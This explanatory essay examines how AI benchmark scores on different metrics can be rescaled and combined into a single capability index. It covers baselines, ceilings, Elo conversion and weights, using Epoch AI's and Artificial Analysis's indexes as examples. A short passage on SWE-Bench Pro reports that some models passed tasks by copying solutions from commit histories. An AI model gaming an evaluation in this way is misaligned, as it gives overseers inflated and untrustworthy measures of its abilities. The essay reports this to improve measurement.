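# Whether incommensurable metrics can be combined into a single capability index

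## What a capability index combines, and why its inputs have no common unit

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model does on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or metric. The metric varies between benchmarks and may be the share of correct answers, the typical size of a prediction error, or a rating earned in head-to-head contests. Whoever builds an index has to turn these into one figure per model.

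People combine benchmarks into an index because individual benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in the scores. The gap was small enough on 29 of them for the paper to rate their saturation high or very high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated. The exact count depends on how the paper estimated noise. It treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results, and this makes the noise look larger. Using the full n hardly changed the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18%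 of them stayed in the same saturation class.

Missing scores add to the problem. Two models can be compared directly only on a benchmark that both have taken, and often there is none. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That was about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, even after they dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results. A shared benchmark may not help either if it is far too hard or far too easy for both models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger.

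Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around both problems. In mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI links through models that have been tested on several of them. The fitting method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

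### Three kinds of metric

Classification metrics summarise how often a model assigns items to their correct categories. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. F1 suits tasks such as spotting fraud, where the cases to be found are rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall R (the share of real cases that the model flags), or 2PR/(P + R). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

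Some ranking metrics score the order in which a model lists items, while others rank the models themselves. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), common in the evaluation of search engines, is of the first kind. Each item contributes its relevance divided by log₂(position + 1), so a good document counts for less in tenth place than in first. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order. Pairwise win rate and Elo rank models. The win rate is the share of head-to-head contests that a model wins. Elo, which comes from chess, converts the results of such contests into ratings, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 per contest.

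Regression metrics measure how far numerical predictions fall from the true values. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. It has the same unit as the predicted quantity, such as dollars, degrees or grams, and lower is better. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from always predicting the mean of the true values. It has no unit, and higher is better.

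These metrics do not even share a method for estimating noise. Akhtar and colleagues used one formula for accuracy, F1 and other averages over a fixed test set, and they note that Elo ratings and scores from judges need their own formulas. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271 on a benchmark where human graders rate interactive 3D scenes, and by 79 to 75 on a robotics benchmark. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the 47-point lead is larger than the 4-point lead. Epoch AI avoids this problem in the ECI by leaving out Elo-style benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, since its method needs scores between 0 and 1. As a result, the ECI does not count abilities that show up only in those benchmarks.

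### An example with four models

Suppose four models take three tests. The first is a multiple-choice quiz, scored by accuracy. In the second, the models rank documents by relevance, and the metric is NDCG. In the third, they estimate the weight of parcels from written descriptions, and the metric is RMSE. Each test has a chance baseline, which is the score of a system with no relevant ability, and a ceiling, which is the best achievable score. The quiz has four options per question, so blind guessing gets 0.25, and errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to 0.95. Guessing the mean weight for every parcel gives an RMSE of 100 grams, and random variation in the parcels keeps the error from falling below 20 grams.

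| | Quiz (accuracy) | Document ranking (NDCG) | Parcel weights (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | 0.25 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.86 | 36 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 26 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 60 |
| Model D | 0.40 | 0.58 | 70 |

A beats C on every test, and C beats D on every test. B is harder to compare with the others because it has the best quiz score and the smallest error but is the worst of the four at ranking documents.

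A naive index would add the two scores where higher is better and subtract the error. With errors in grams, A gets 0.60 + 0.86 − 36 = −34.54 and B gets 0.88 + 0.51 − 26 = −24.61, so B wins. If the same errors are recorded in kilograms, A gets 0.60 + 0.86 − 0.036 = 1.424 and B gets 0.88 + 0.51 − 0.026 = 1.364, so A wins even though the models and their predictions haven't changed.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

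*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard account of this problem. Stevens was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had spent seven years on whether human sensation could be measured and had ended in disagreement. He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how far the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

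On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any increasing function can be applied to them. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, and the numbers can be changed only by a function of the form ax + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change. Because the zero point on these scales is a convention, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values can only be multiplied by a positive constant, as when converting inches to centimetres. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements in the same way: leaderboard rank is ordinal, an ability score from item response theory would be interval, and training time or energy use is ratio.

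A statement about measurements is therefore meaningful, in the technical sense, only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change that the scales allow. A false statement can be meaningful in this sense. "A's error is smaller than C's" holds in grams, kilograms or ounces. But "B has the higher total" is true in grams and false in kilograms, so the naive index's ranking is not meaningful.

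The rule also applies to less obvious claims, such as the claim that B is ahead of A at judging weights by as much as C is ahead of D. In the table, both gaps in RMSE are 10 grams. But R² is an equally respectable summary of the same predictions, and on this test it equals 1 − (RMSE/100)². It is 0.87 for A and 0.93 for B, a gap of 0.06, but 0.64 for C and 0.51 for D, a gap of 0.13. Both metrics rank the four models in the same order, but the two gaps are equal only in RMSE. Something more is needed to show that equal gaps in grams of error are also equal gaps in skill.

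Accuracy raises the same difficulty. The number of correct answers is on a ratio scale, so 80 right answers are twice as many as 40, but accuracy is safe to treat only as an ordinal measure of ability. If the last questions are the hard ones, going from 0.90 to 0.95 may take a much larger gain in ability than going from 0.50 to 0.55.

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, disagree about how much this matters. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue that many ranking metrics are not interval scales. They also argue that the scale of some metrics changes from query to query with the number of relevant documents, so averaging over queries is "mixing apples with oranges". In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) replies that an interval scale requires only that differences anywhere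 on the scale be comparable as amounts of the underlying attribute. In his example, a $50 raise for professors at one grade may add as much utility as a $100 raise at the next, so a scale that is sound for money must be remapped before it can measure utility. In their *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante and colleagues object that meaningfulness is a property of statements, and that a metric does not become an interval scale just because its numbers make intuitive sense.

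The pay example is a reason for caution about capability indexes, whoever is right about search engines. Such an index is meant to measure capability, and a metric can count right answers accurately without being a sound measure of capability. Stevens thought that averaging ordinal data was strictly improper, but he saw that it often led to fruitful results and advised against outlawing it. He wrote that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, so how much harm an average does is partly an empirical question.

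Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. Absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, it is meaningful to say that Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Fable 5.2 can't be called 16% more capable than GPT-5, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and different anchors would change the percentage.

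### Two senses of "incommensurable"

The naive index fails because a share of correct answers and a number of grams have no common unit. This is incommensurability in the simplest sense, and it has a technical remedy. Expressing each score as a fraction of the distance between its chance baseline and its ceiling cancels the grams.

Removing the units leaves the harder problem of how to trade one metric against another. Moving from A to B raises quiz accuracy by 0.28 and reduces the error by 10 grams, but lowers NDCG by 0.35. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much skill at ranking documents a given amount of quiz knowledge is worth, and there may be no determinate rate. In the theory of value, Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) proposes calling two values incommensurable when no scale with a common unit measures both. Her example is fairness and pleasure,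 because nobody can say that one is 20 units more valuable than the other. Without such a unit, there is no general rate at which to substitute one for the other. Putting two test scores on a scale from 0 to 1 gives them a common range but does not determine what a step on each is worth.

Chang reserves the word "incomparable" for pairs that cannot be ranked at all, though some philosophers treat it as a synonym for "incommensurable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes. The distinction matters because two things that lack a common unit can still be ranked. They may have an order, as in a list of priorities, or one may be better by a rough margin that nobody can state exactly. A is a better model than C on any view that counts all three tests in its favour, and we need no exchange rate to see it.

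She also insists that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. One stick can be greater than another in length but not in mass, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater without specifying the respect. "More capable" also needs a specified respect. A company that sorts legal documents has good reason to prefer A, while a parcel depot has good reason to prefer B. A general index needs a broader consideration that covers both, and Perrier doubts that one always exists. He writes that a single linear scale for capability might not exist where a system excels at some tasks and lags at others.

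The same problem arises with real models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version. The general index ranks Astra two points higher, but that ranking depends on an exchange rate between mathematics and programming that comes from the choice of benchmarks and the fitting method. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and chose one mainly for simplicity. The table sets no exchange rate for A and B, so which is more capable remains an open question.

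## Chance baselines and ceilings for classification, ranking and regression scores

The naive index in the four-model example failed because it mixed grams with shares of correct answers. The usual remedy is to replace each raw score s by its position between the test's chance baseline b and its ceiling c:

rescaled score = (s − b) / (c − b)

The result is 0 at the chance baseline and 1 at the ceiling. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative. Model A's error of 36 grams on the parcel test becomes (36 − 100)/(20 − 100) = 0.80, and the result would be the same in kilograms or ounces.

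| | Quiz | Document ranking | Parcel weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Model B | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.925 | 0.708 |
| Model C | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Model D | 0.214 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.330 |

A plain average puts B just ahead of A, but changing the endpoints can reverse that order even though the raw scores stay the same. On any one test, the gap between two models' rescaled scores is their raw gap divided by c − b, so moving an endpoint changes how much each raw point counts. If the person building the index overlooks the errors in the quiz's answer key and sets its ceiling to 1, A leads by 0.6889 to 0.6883. If they also assume that a perfect model would make no error on the parcels, A leads by 0.636 to 0.627.

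### The zero of each metric

The chance baseline is the score of a strategy that needs no ability. The table adds one metric to those introduced earlier, the Brier score, which is common in forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Metric | Strategy that needs no ability | Chance baseline |
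|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, k options per question | Pick an option at random | 1/k |
| F1, with a share p of positive cases | Call every case positive | 2p/(1 + p) |
| AUC | Give the cases random scores | 0.5 |
| NDCG | List the items in random order | Above 0, depending on the list |
| RMSE (lower is better) | Always predict the mean | Standard deviation of the true values |
| R² | Always predict the mean | 0 |
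| Brier score (lower is better) | Always say 50% | 0.25 |

On a multiple-choice test, the rescaled score estimates the share of questions a model knows the answers to, assuming it picks at random on the rest. If that share is q and each question has four options, the model's accuracy s will be about q + (1 − q)/4. Solving for q gives (s − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), which is the rescaled score with a ceiling of 1, so an accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers. This interpretation fails when the model has partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, gets an accuracy of about 0.50 and a rescaled score of 0.33 without knowing a single answer. If the number of options k varies, the baseline is the average of 1/k over the questions, which is 0.375 for a test that is half true-or-false and half four-option.

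The baseline for F1 depends on p, the share of cases that are positive. A system that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2p/(1 + p). Flagging a random half of the cases gives about the same precision but half the recall, so flagging everything is the best strategy for a system that never looks at the cases. The baseline is about 0.02 if 1% of transactions are fraudulent and 0.67 if half are. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore a good result at the 1% fraud rate, where it rescales to 0.59, but at the 50% rate it is worse than flagging everything and rescales to −0.20. Raw accuracy is also misleading when positives are rare, since a system that flags nothing is right 99% of the time at the 1% fraud rate.

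AUC is simpler because its chance baseline is always 0.5. Random scores rank a positive case above a negative one half the time, however rare the positives are. The rescaled score, 2 × AUC − 1, is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

NDCG's chance baseline depends on the length of the list and the relevance of its documents. It is above zero because relevant documents add to the score in any position. In a random order, each document is equally likely to land in each position, so the expected total is the sum of the relevances times the average of 1/log₂(position + 1) over the list. Dividing that by the best possible total gives the baseline. For ten documents, the average is 0.454. If one document is relevant, the best possible total is 1 and the baseline is 0.45. If five are equally relevant, the expected total is 2.27, the best possible total is 2.95, and the baseline is 0.77. A list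 of about 32 documents with one relevant document would have the baseline of 0.30 used in the four-model example.

An NDCG of 0.75 can therefore be good on one query and worse than random on another. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr object that ranking metrics change their scale from query to query. Rescaling each query separately before averaging partly fixes this, because the endpoints then match across queries, though the steps in between may still differ. Queries for which every document is equally relevant must be excluded, because their baseline and ceiling are both 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

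For regression, always predicting the mean gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true values, which is 100 grams in the parcel test. It also gives an R² of 0, but R² has no lower limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict models' time horizons from their scores on single benchmarks, the R² was negative for SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, which means that predicting the average would have been more accurate.

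The Brier baseline of 0.25 suits events that happen about half the time, but it is too easy to beat for rarer events. A forecaster who knows only that 10% of such events happen, and says 10% every time, gets an average Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. On a scale where 0.25 maps to 0 and a perfect score maps to 1, that becomes 0.64, although the forecaster can't tell which events are more likely than others. If the base rate p is public knowledge, p(1 − p) is the better baseline.

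### When uniform guessing is the wrong baseline

A model without the tested ability can often score higher than random guessing, which makes the random-guessing score the wrong zero. If C is the correct answer to 35% of the questions in a four-option test, a model that always answers C scores 0.35, which rescales to 0.13 with a baseline of 0.25. Shuffling the options removes the advantage, because each position is then correct about equally often.

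Reading-comprehension tests have a less visible version of the problem, since a model may be able to answer some questions from general knowledge or from the wording of the options. A tester can measure this by removing the passages and running the test again. Suppose models still score 0.45. A score of 0.60 with the passages then rescales to 0.27 if zero is set at 0.45, and to 0.47 if it is set at the chance level of 0.25. For a test of reading, 0.45 is the right zero. The choice is less clear for an index of general capability, because the 0.45 partly reflects knowledge, which such an index should arguably count. The baseline therefore depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In an index fitted with item response theory, setting the baseline too low makes weak models look more capable than they are.

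Scores for agents (models that act through tools) need the same check. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. An agent that returns empty responses passes those tasks, which gives it a success rate of 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Assuming a baseline of zero would mean counting all 38% as ability.

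Task design can bring the baseline back to zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows across several apps. Its scoring separates objectives, which the agent has to achieve, from guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. Only objectives earn credit, so an idle agent gets nothing. Another component of the company's Intelligence Index seems to reward inaction. It gives a 5% weight to 1 minus the hallucination rate on 3,000 factual questions. A model that declined every question would make no false statements, so it would presumably get full marks on that component.

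The chance baseline also depends on the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the ECI takes each model's highest score across evaluation settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort, to capture the upper end of its ability. The baseline 1/k, however, is the average result of guessing in a single run. On a test with 100 four-option questions, guessing gives rescaled scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of five such runs would average about 0.07. The effect is small on long tests and hardly matters for strong models, but it raises the score expected from guessing for models that have had more tries.

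### Scores below chance

Epoch AI found three models that did worse than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each got 15%, and open-mistral-7b got 13%. They scored below chance because answers that weren't in the prescribed format received no points. With a baseline of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, these scores rescale to −0.13 and −0.16.

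A negative score can have other causes too. Trick questions may draw a model towards one wrong answer, so that it does worse than a model that knows nothing about the subject. A classifier with an AUC of 0.30 has learned something about the cases, and would get 0.70 if someone reversed its scores. The result may also be noise, since a model that guesses at random scores below the chance average about half the time. Reading some of the model's answers first helps the tester decide what to do. If the problem is formatting, for example, the tester can extract the answers more leniently, or keep the strict rule and accept that the test also measures how well the model follows instructions.

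When noise puts a score below the guessing rate, the corrected score is negative, and the main options are to keep it or replace it with zero. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses zero in an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The formula is max(0, (raw score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate)), with the guessing rates and maxima taken from the benchmark's documentation. WeirdML scores need this rescaling because some tasks have a substantial guessing rate and some have a maximum below 100%.

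Replacing negative scores with zero introduces a small bias. In the test with 100 four-option questions, it removes the unlucky guessers' negative scores but keeps the lucky ones' positive scores, so the average for pure guessing rises from 0 to about 0.02. Keeping the negative values avoids this bias when scores are averaged, but a fitted statistical model may not allow them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI moves every score into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting. A model that got 15% on GPQA Diamond and one that got 25% would both enter the fit at 0.001. To be included, a model needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so it can't qualify with only scores near the bottom of the range.

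*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* leaves the raw scores unchanged and builds the guessing rate into the fitted curve, which starts at 0.25 instead of 0 for a four-option exam. A raw score of 0.20 then counts as ordinary noise around that floor. This seems preferable where the fitting method allows it, because it doesn't alter the data or the size of the noise near the floor.

### Broken tasks and the ceiling

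If a share e of a benchmark's tasks is broken so that correct solutions earn no credit, the ceiling is 1 − e. Ho and colleagues noted in the paper behind the ECI that benchmark errors could hold scores below 100%, and Epoch AI now rescales for them where it knows the error rate. The main example is its own benchmark FrontierMath, whose first version had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest group. The ceilings were therefore about 0.57 and 0.60, and a raw score of 0.40 in Tiers 1–3 becomes 0.70 after rescaling.

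Estimates of the error rate can change considerably during an audit. In a notice of 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the figure at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A raw score of 0.50 on the old version would have been rescaled to 0.75 with the May estimate and 0.86 with the June one. The ECI uses only the new result for models tested on both versions.

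Faulty tests can also lower the ceiling of a coding benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real issues in open-source software, and automated tests check the results. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark (0.594 × 0.276) is therefore broken, so the ceiling is at most 0.84. Applying the 59.4% rate to every task would put the ceiling at about 0.41, but the audited tasks were not a random sample.

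OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit of the full set, reported in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others had tests that required the original programmers' exact class names, which the model had no way to infer. Together, these estimates put the ceiling between 0.70 and 0.85, so a raw score of 0.60 is between 71% and 86% of the highest achievable score.

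A ceiling of 0.70 also appears to be too low. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that leading models' pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With that ceiling, the best model would have a rescaled score of 1.15, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks. They could do this in at least two ways. The first is cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The second is memorisation, since a model that has memorised the original solution can reproduce a class name that it could not have worked out.

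The other is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. NeuronFeed reports that human reviewers in the same audit judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete solution may pass. The AI reviewers flagged only 4.1% for this reason. This fault alone doesn't lower the ceiling, because a perfect model still passes the task. If these tasks had no other fault, the ceiling would be about 0.79 instead of 0.70. But the reviewers often found several faults in one task, so the true figure is probably in between.

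Tests that fail correct work lower the ceiling, and tests that pass bad work raise the baseline. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 20 fail every solution and 10 pass any solution. A perfect model gets 80 and a model with no ability gets 10, so the baseline b is 0.10 and the ceiling c is 0.80. An auditor would report an error rate of 30%, but an index builder needs a separate figure for each kind of error to set both endpoints. *Every benchmark is broken* reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, that looked for tasks that pass bad work. The auditor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered the instructions. It gave 15 tasks a low rating, and a manual check confirmed problems in 13 of them. The benchmark's creators had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had run an adversarial agent to look for ways to cheat.

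In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a programme of benchmark reviews meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 October). In the 23 October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported one new Verified grade and three new Flawed grades, while another four benchmarks lacked enough information for a verdict. These grades help decide which benchmarks to include, but a Flawed grade does not by itself give a value for c. Because the ECI corrects only for known error rates, a benchmark that nobody has audited keeps a ceiling of 1. If two benchmarks have the same share of broken tasks but only one has been audited, models get a higher rescaled score for the same work on the audited one.

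### Noise and human performance

Some tasks have a ceiling below perfection even when every label is correct. In the parcel test, two parcels with the same description can differ in weight, and no model that sees only the descriptions can predict the difference. If the weights of such parcels vary with a standard deviation of 20 grams, the best achievable RMSE is 20 grams and the best achievable R² is 1 − 20²/100² = 0.96. In forecasting, if each of a set of events has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and gets an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Measured against a perfect score of 0, this forecaster would look only slightly better than one who always says 50% and scores 0.25.

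This kind of noise is harder to measure than errors in an answer key, because the tester needs repeated observations of the same case, such as several parcels with identical descriptions or several people's labels for the same text. Without them, the best score any model has reached shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

Human expert performance differs from a ceiling, which is the highest score that the tasks and the scoring rule allow. People may fall well short of that score because of fatigue, time limits or lack of knowledge. Mantell and Stewart report that in Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty, while the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20%. Setting the ceiling c to 0.85 would give this model a rescaled score of 0.24. A future model that wins 95% of its runs would score 1.12, or exactly 1 if the index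 caps its scores. With a cap, progress beyond the human level would no longer raise the score.

Which humans took the test also matters. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places human results on the scale that underlies the ECI, and notes that such data are sparse and inconsistently collected across difficulty levels. Human results are more useful as reference points on a scale than as its maximum, because readers can then see whether a model is above or below the experts, and the scale still has room above them.

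### Metrics without an upper limit

Elo ratings, money earned and task durations have no ceiling, so the formula has no value for c. The simplest solution is to leave such metrics out, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes for Elo-style benchmarks. Ho and colleagues likewise generally chose metrics that resemble an accuracy out of 100%, which avoids arbitrary endpoints. A metric that starts out unbounded can still be included, however. The ECI now covers 59 benchmarks, including a set of time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reports these as durations, so they have to be converted to a range from 0 to 1 before the fit.

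A log scale is a natural choice for durations. On it, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. Epoch AI used the natural logarithm of METR's time horizons in its study of whether progress had accelerated, because the logarithms grow roughly linearly over time. Ho and colleagues provide some independent support for this choice. They fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then checked it on the others. The R² was 0.85, so equal steps on their scale correspond roughly to equal ratios of duration.

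A logarithmic scale still has no upper limit, so someone has to choose the endpoints. If one minute is 0 and 40 hours is 1, a time horizon of one hour becomes 0.53 and one of ten hours becomes 0.82. Without the logarithm, they would be 0.02 and 0.25. Raising the upper endpoint to 400 hours lowers the log-scale values to 0.41 and 0.63. Logarithms are also awkward for money, because a model running a simulated business can end up with nothing or in debt, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

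An Elo rating can be converted to a scale with natural endpoints by computing the model's expected score against a fixed opponent. For a model rated R and an opponent rated R₀, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400)). If there are no draws, this is the probability of winning, which is 0 for a model that always loses and 1 for one that always wins. The gap between two models' expected scores depends on the opponent. On the benchmark of interactive 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1271. Against an opponent rated 1300, their expected scores are 0.53 and 0.46, a gap of 0.07. Against one rated 1000, they are 0.86 and 0.83, and the gap is about half as large. If the opponent is so weak that both models nearly always win, the gap almost disappears, as it does on a saturated benchmark, and the index needs a new opponent.

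Artificial Analysis uses a linear formula to include Elo ratings from its AA-Briefcase benchmark in its Intelligence Index. The benchmark gives models realistic office projects and rates their work on an Elo scale, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. The formula is (Elo − 500)/2000, with results limited to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort therefore scores 0.25, and each further 100 Elo points add 0.05. Because the benchmark has a weight of 15%, those 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index, which runs to 100. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later additions do not change it.

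The two conversions space strong models very differently. On Artificial Analysis's straight line, a rise from 1000 to 1400 adds 0.20, and so does a rise from 1400 to 1800. In expected score against an opponent rated 1000, the first rise adds 0.41 and the second only 0.08. The straight line keeps strong models distinguishable, but its endpoints are conventions. A model rated 500 has some ability, one rated 2500 isn't perfect, and Artificial Analysis says it may change the range as models improve. An expected score is easier to interpret at both ends, so it seems better for comparing models rated near the opponent. The straight line is more practical for a long series in which models improve a great deal.

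Even the distances between Elo ratings depend partly on the fitting method. Between versions 1 and 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis changed only how it fits the ratings to the comparisons. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. The company also converts a bounded metric into an unbounded one. Part of the AA-Briefcase grade is a pass rate on a checklist, which Artificial Analysis turns into Elo by treating the models' checklist results as head-to-head matches.

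### The curve between the endpoints

Even when every baseline and ceiling is measured correctly, a model's rescaled score can depend on the choice of metric. In the parcel test, RMSE and R² rank the four models in the same order. Their endpoints also correspond exactly, since always predicting the mean gives an RMSE of 100 grams and an R² of 0, and the best achievable predictions give 20 grams and 0.96. But the rescaled scores differ everywhere between those endpoints.

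| | Parcel score from RMSE | Parcel score from R² | Average using RMSE | Average using R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.800 | 0.907 | 0.700 | 0.736 |
| Model B | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.708 | 0.724 |
| Model C | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.452 | 0.508 |
| Model D | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.330 | 0.382 |

B has the higher average if the index uses RMSE, but A does if it uses R². A's rescaled scores on the quiz and the document ranking add up to 1.3 and B's to 1.2, so B needs a lead of more than 0.1 on the parcels to have the higher average. Its lead there is 0.125 with RMSE but only 0.065 with R².

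If x is the rescaled score from RMSE, the rescaled score from R² is (5x − 2x²)/3. The two agree at x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope of this curve falls from 5/3 at the bottom to 1/3 at the top, so the same reduction in RMSE adds only a fifth as much near the ceiling as near the baseline. A and B are both close to the ceiling, so switching to R² shrinks the gap between them. Using the logarithm of the error widens it. With 100 grams again as 0 and 20 grams as 1, A gets 0.635 on the parcels and B gets 0.837. B then wins by 0.679 to 0.645, a larger margin than with RMSE.

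Fixing both endpoints therefore does not determine the curve between them, however carefully the endpoints are measured. Choosing the curve requires a judgment about how much an improvement is worth. A parcel depot might be able to base that judgment on its losses. If they grow in proportion to the average squared error, cutting the RMSE from 70 to 60 grams saves about twice as much as cutting it from 36 to 26, and R² has the right shape. If they grow in proportion to the RMSE itself, the two cuts save the same amount. A general capability index has no single user whose losses could determine the curve. Its builder can still rank A above C and C above D, since no increasing curve can reverse a lead on every test, but the order of A and B depends on which curve the builder picks.

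## Averaging rescaled scores

Once every test is scored from 0 to 1, the simplest index is a weighted average of the rescaled scores, with weights that add up to 1. The plain average used so far, which put B at 0.708 and A at 0.700, gives each of the three tests a weight of 1/3.

### Weights as exchange rates

Any set of weights fixes how much gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. On a test with weight w, chance baseline b and ceiling c, each raw point adds w/(c − b) to the index. The quiz runs from 0.25 to 0.95, so one percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01/0.70, or 0.0143, times the quiz's weight. The parcel test spans 80 grams, so cutting RMSE by one gram adds 1/80, or 0.0125, times that test's weight. With equal weights, one percentage point of quiz accuracy adds as much to the index as cutting RMSE by 1.14 grams. If the quiz had twice the weight of the parcel test, the equivalent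 cut would be 2.29 grams.

Equal weights produced the figure of 1.14 grams, which nobody chose on its merits, though people often treat equal weights as neutral. The OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that the weights in a linear average act as trade-offs, although people usually choose them to express importance. It also notes that weighting individual indicators equally favours whichever topic has the most indicators. An equally weighted index with three coding benchmarks and one reading benchmark counts coding three times as much as reading.

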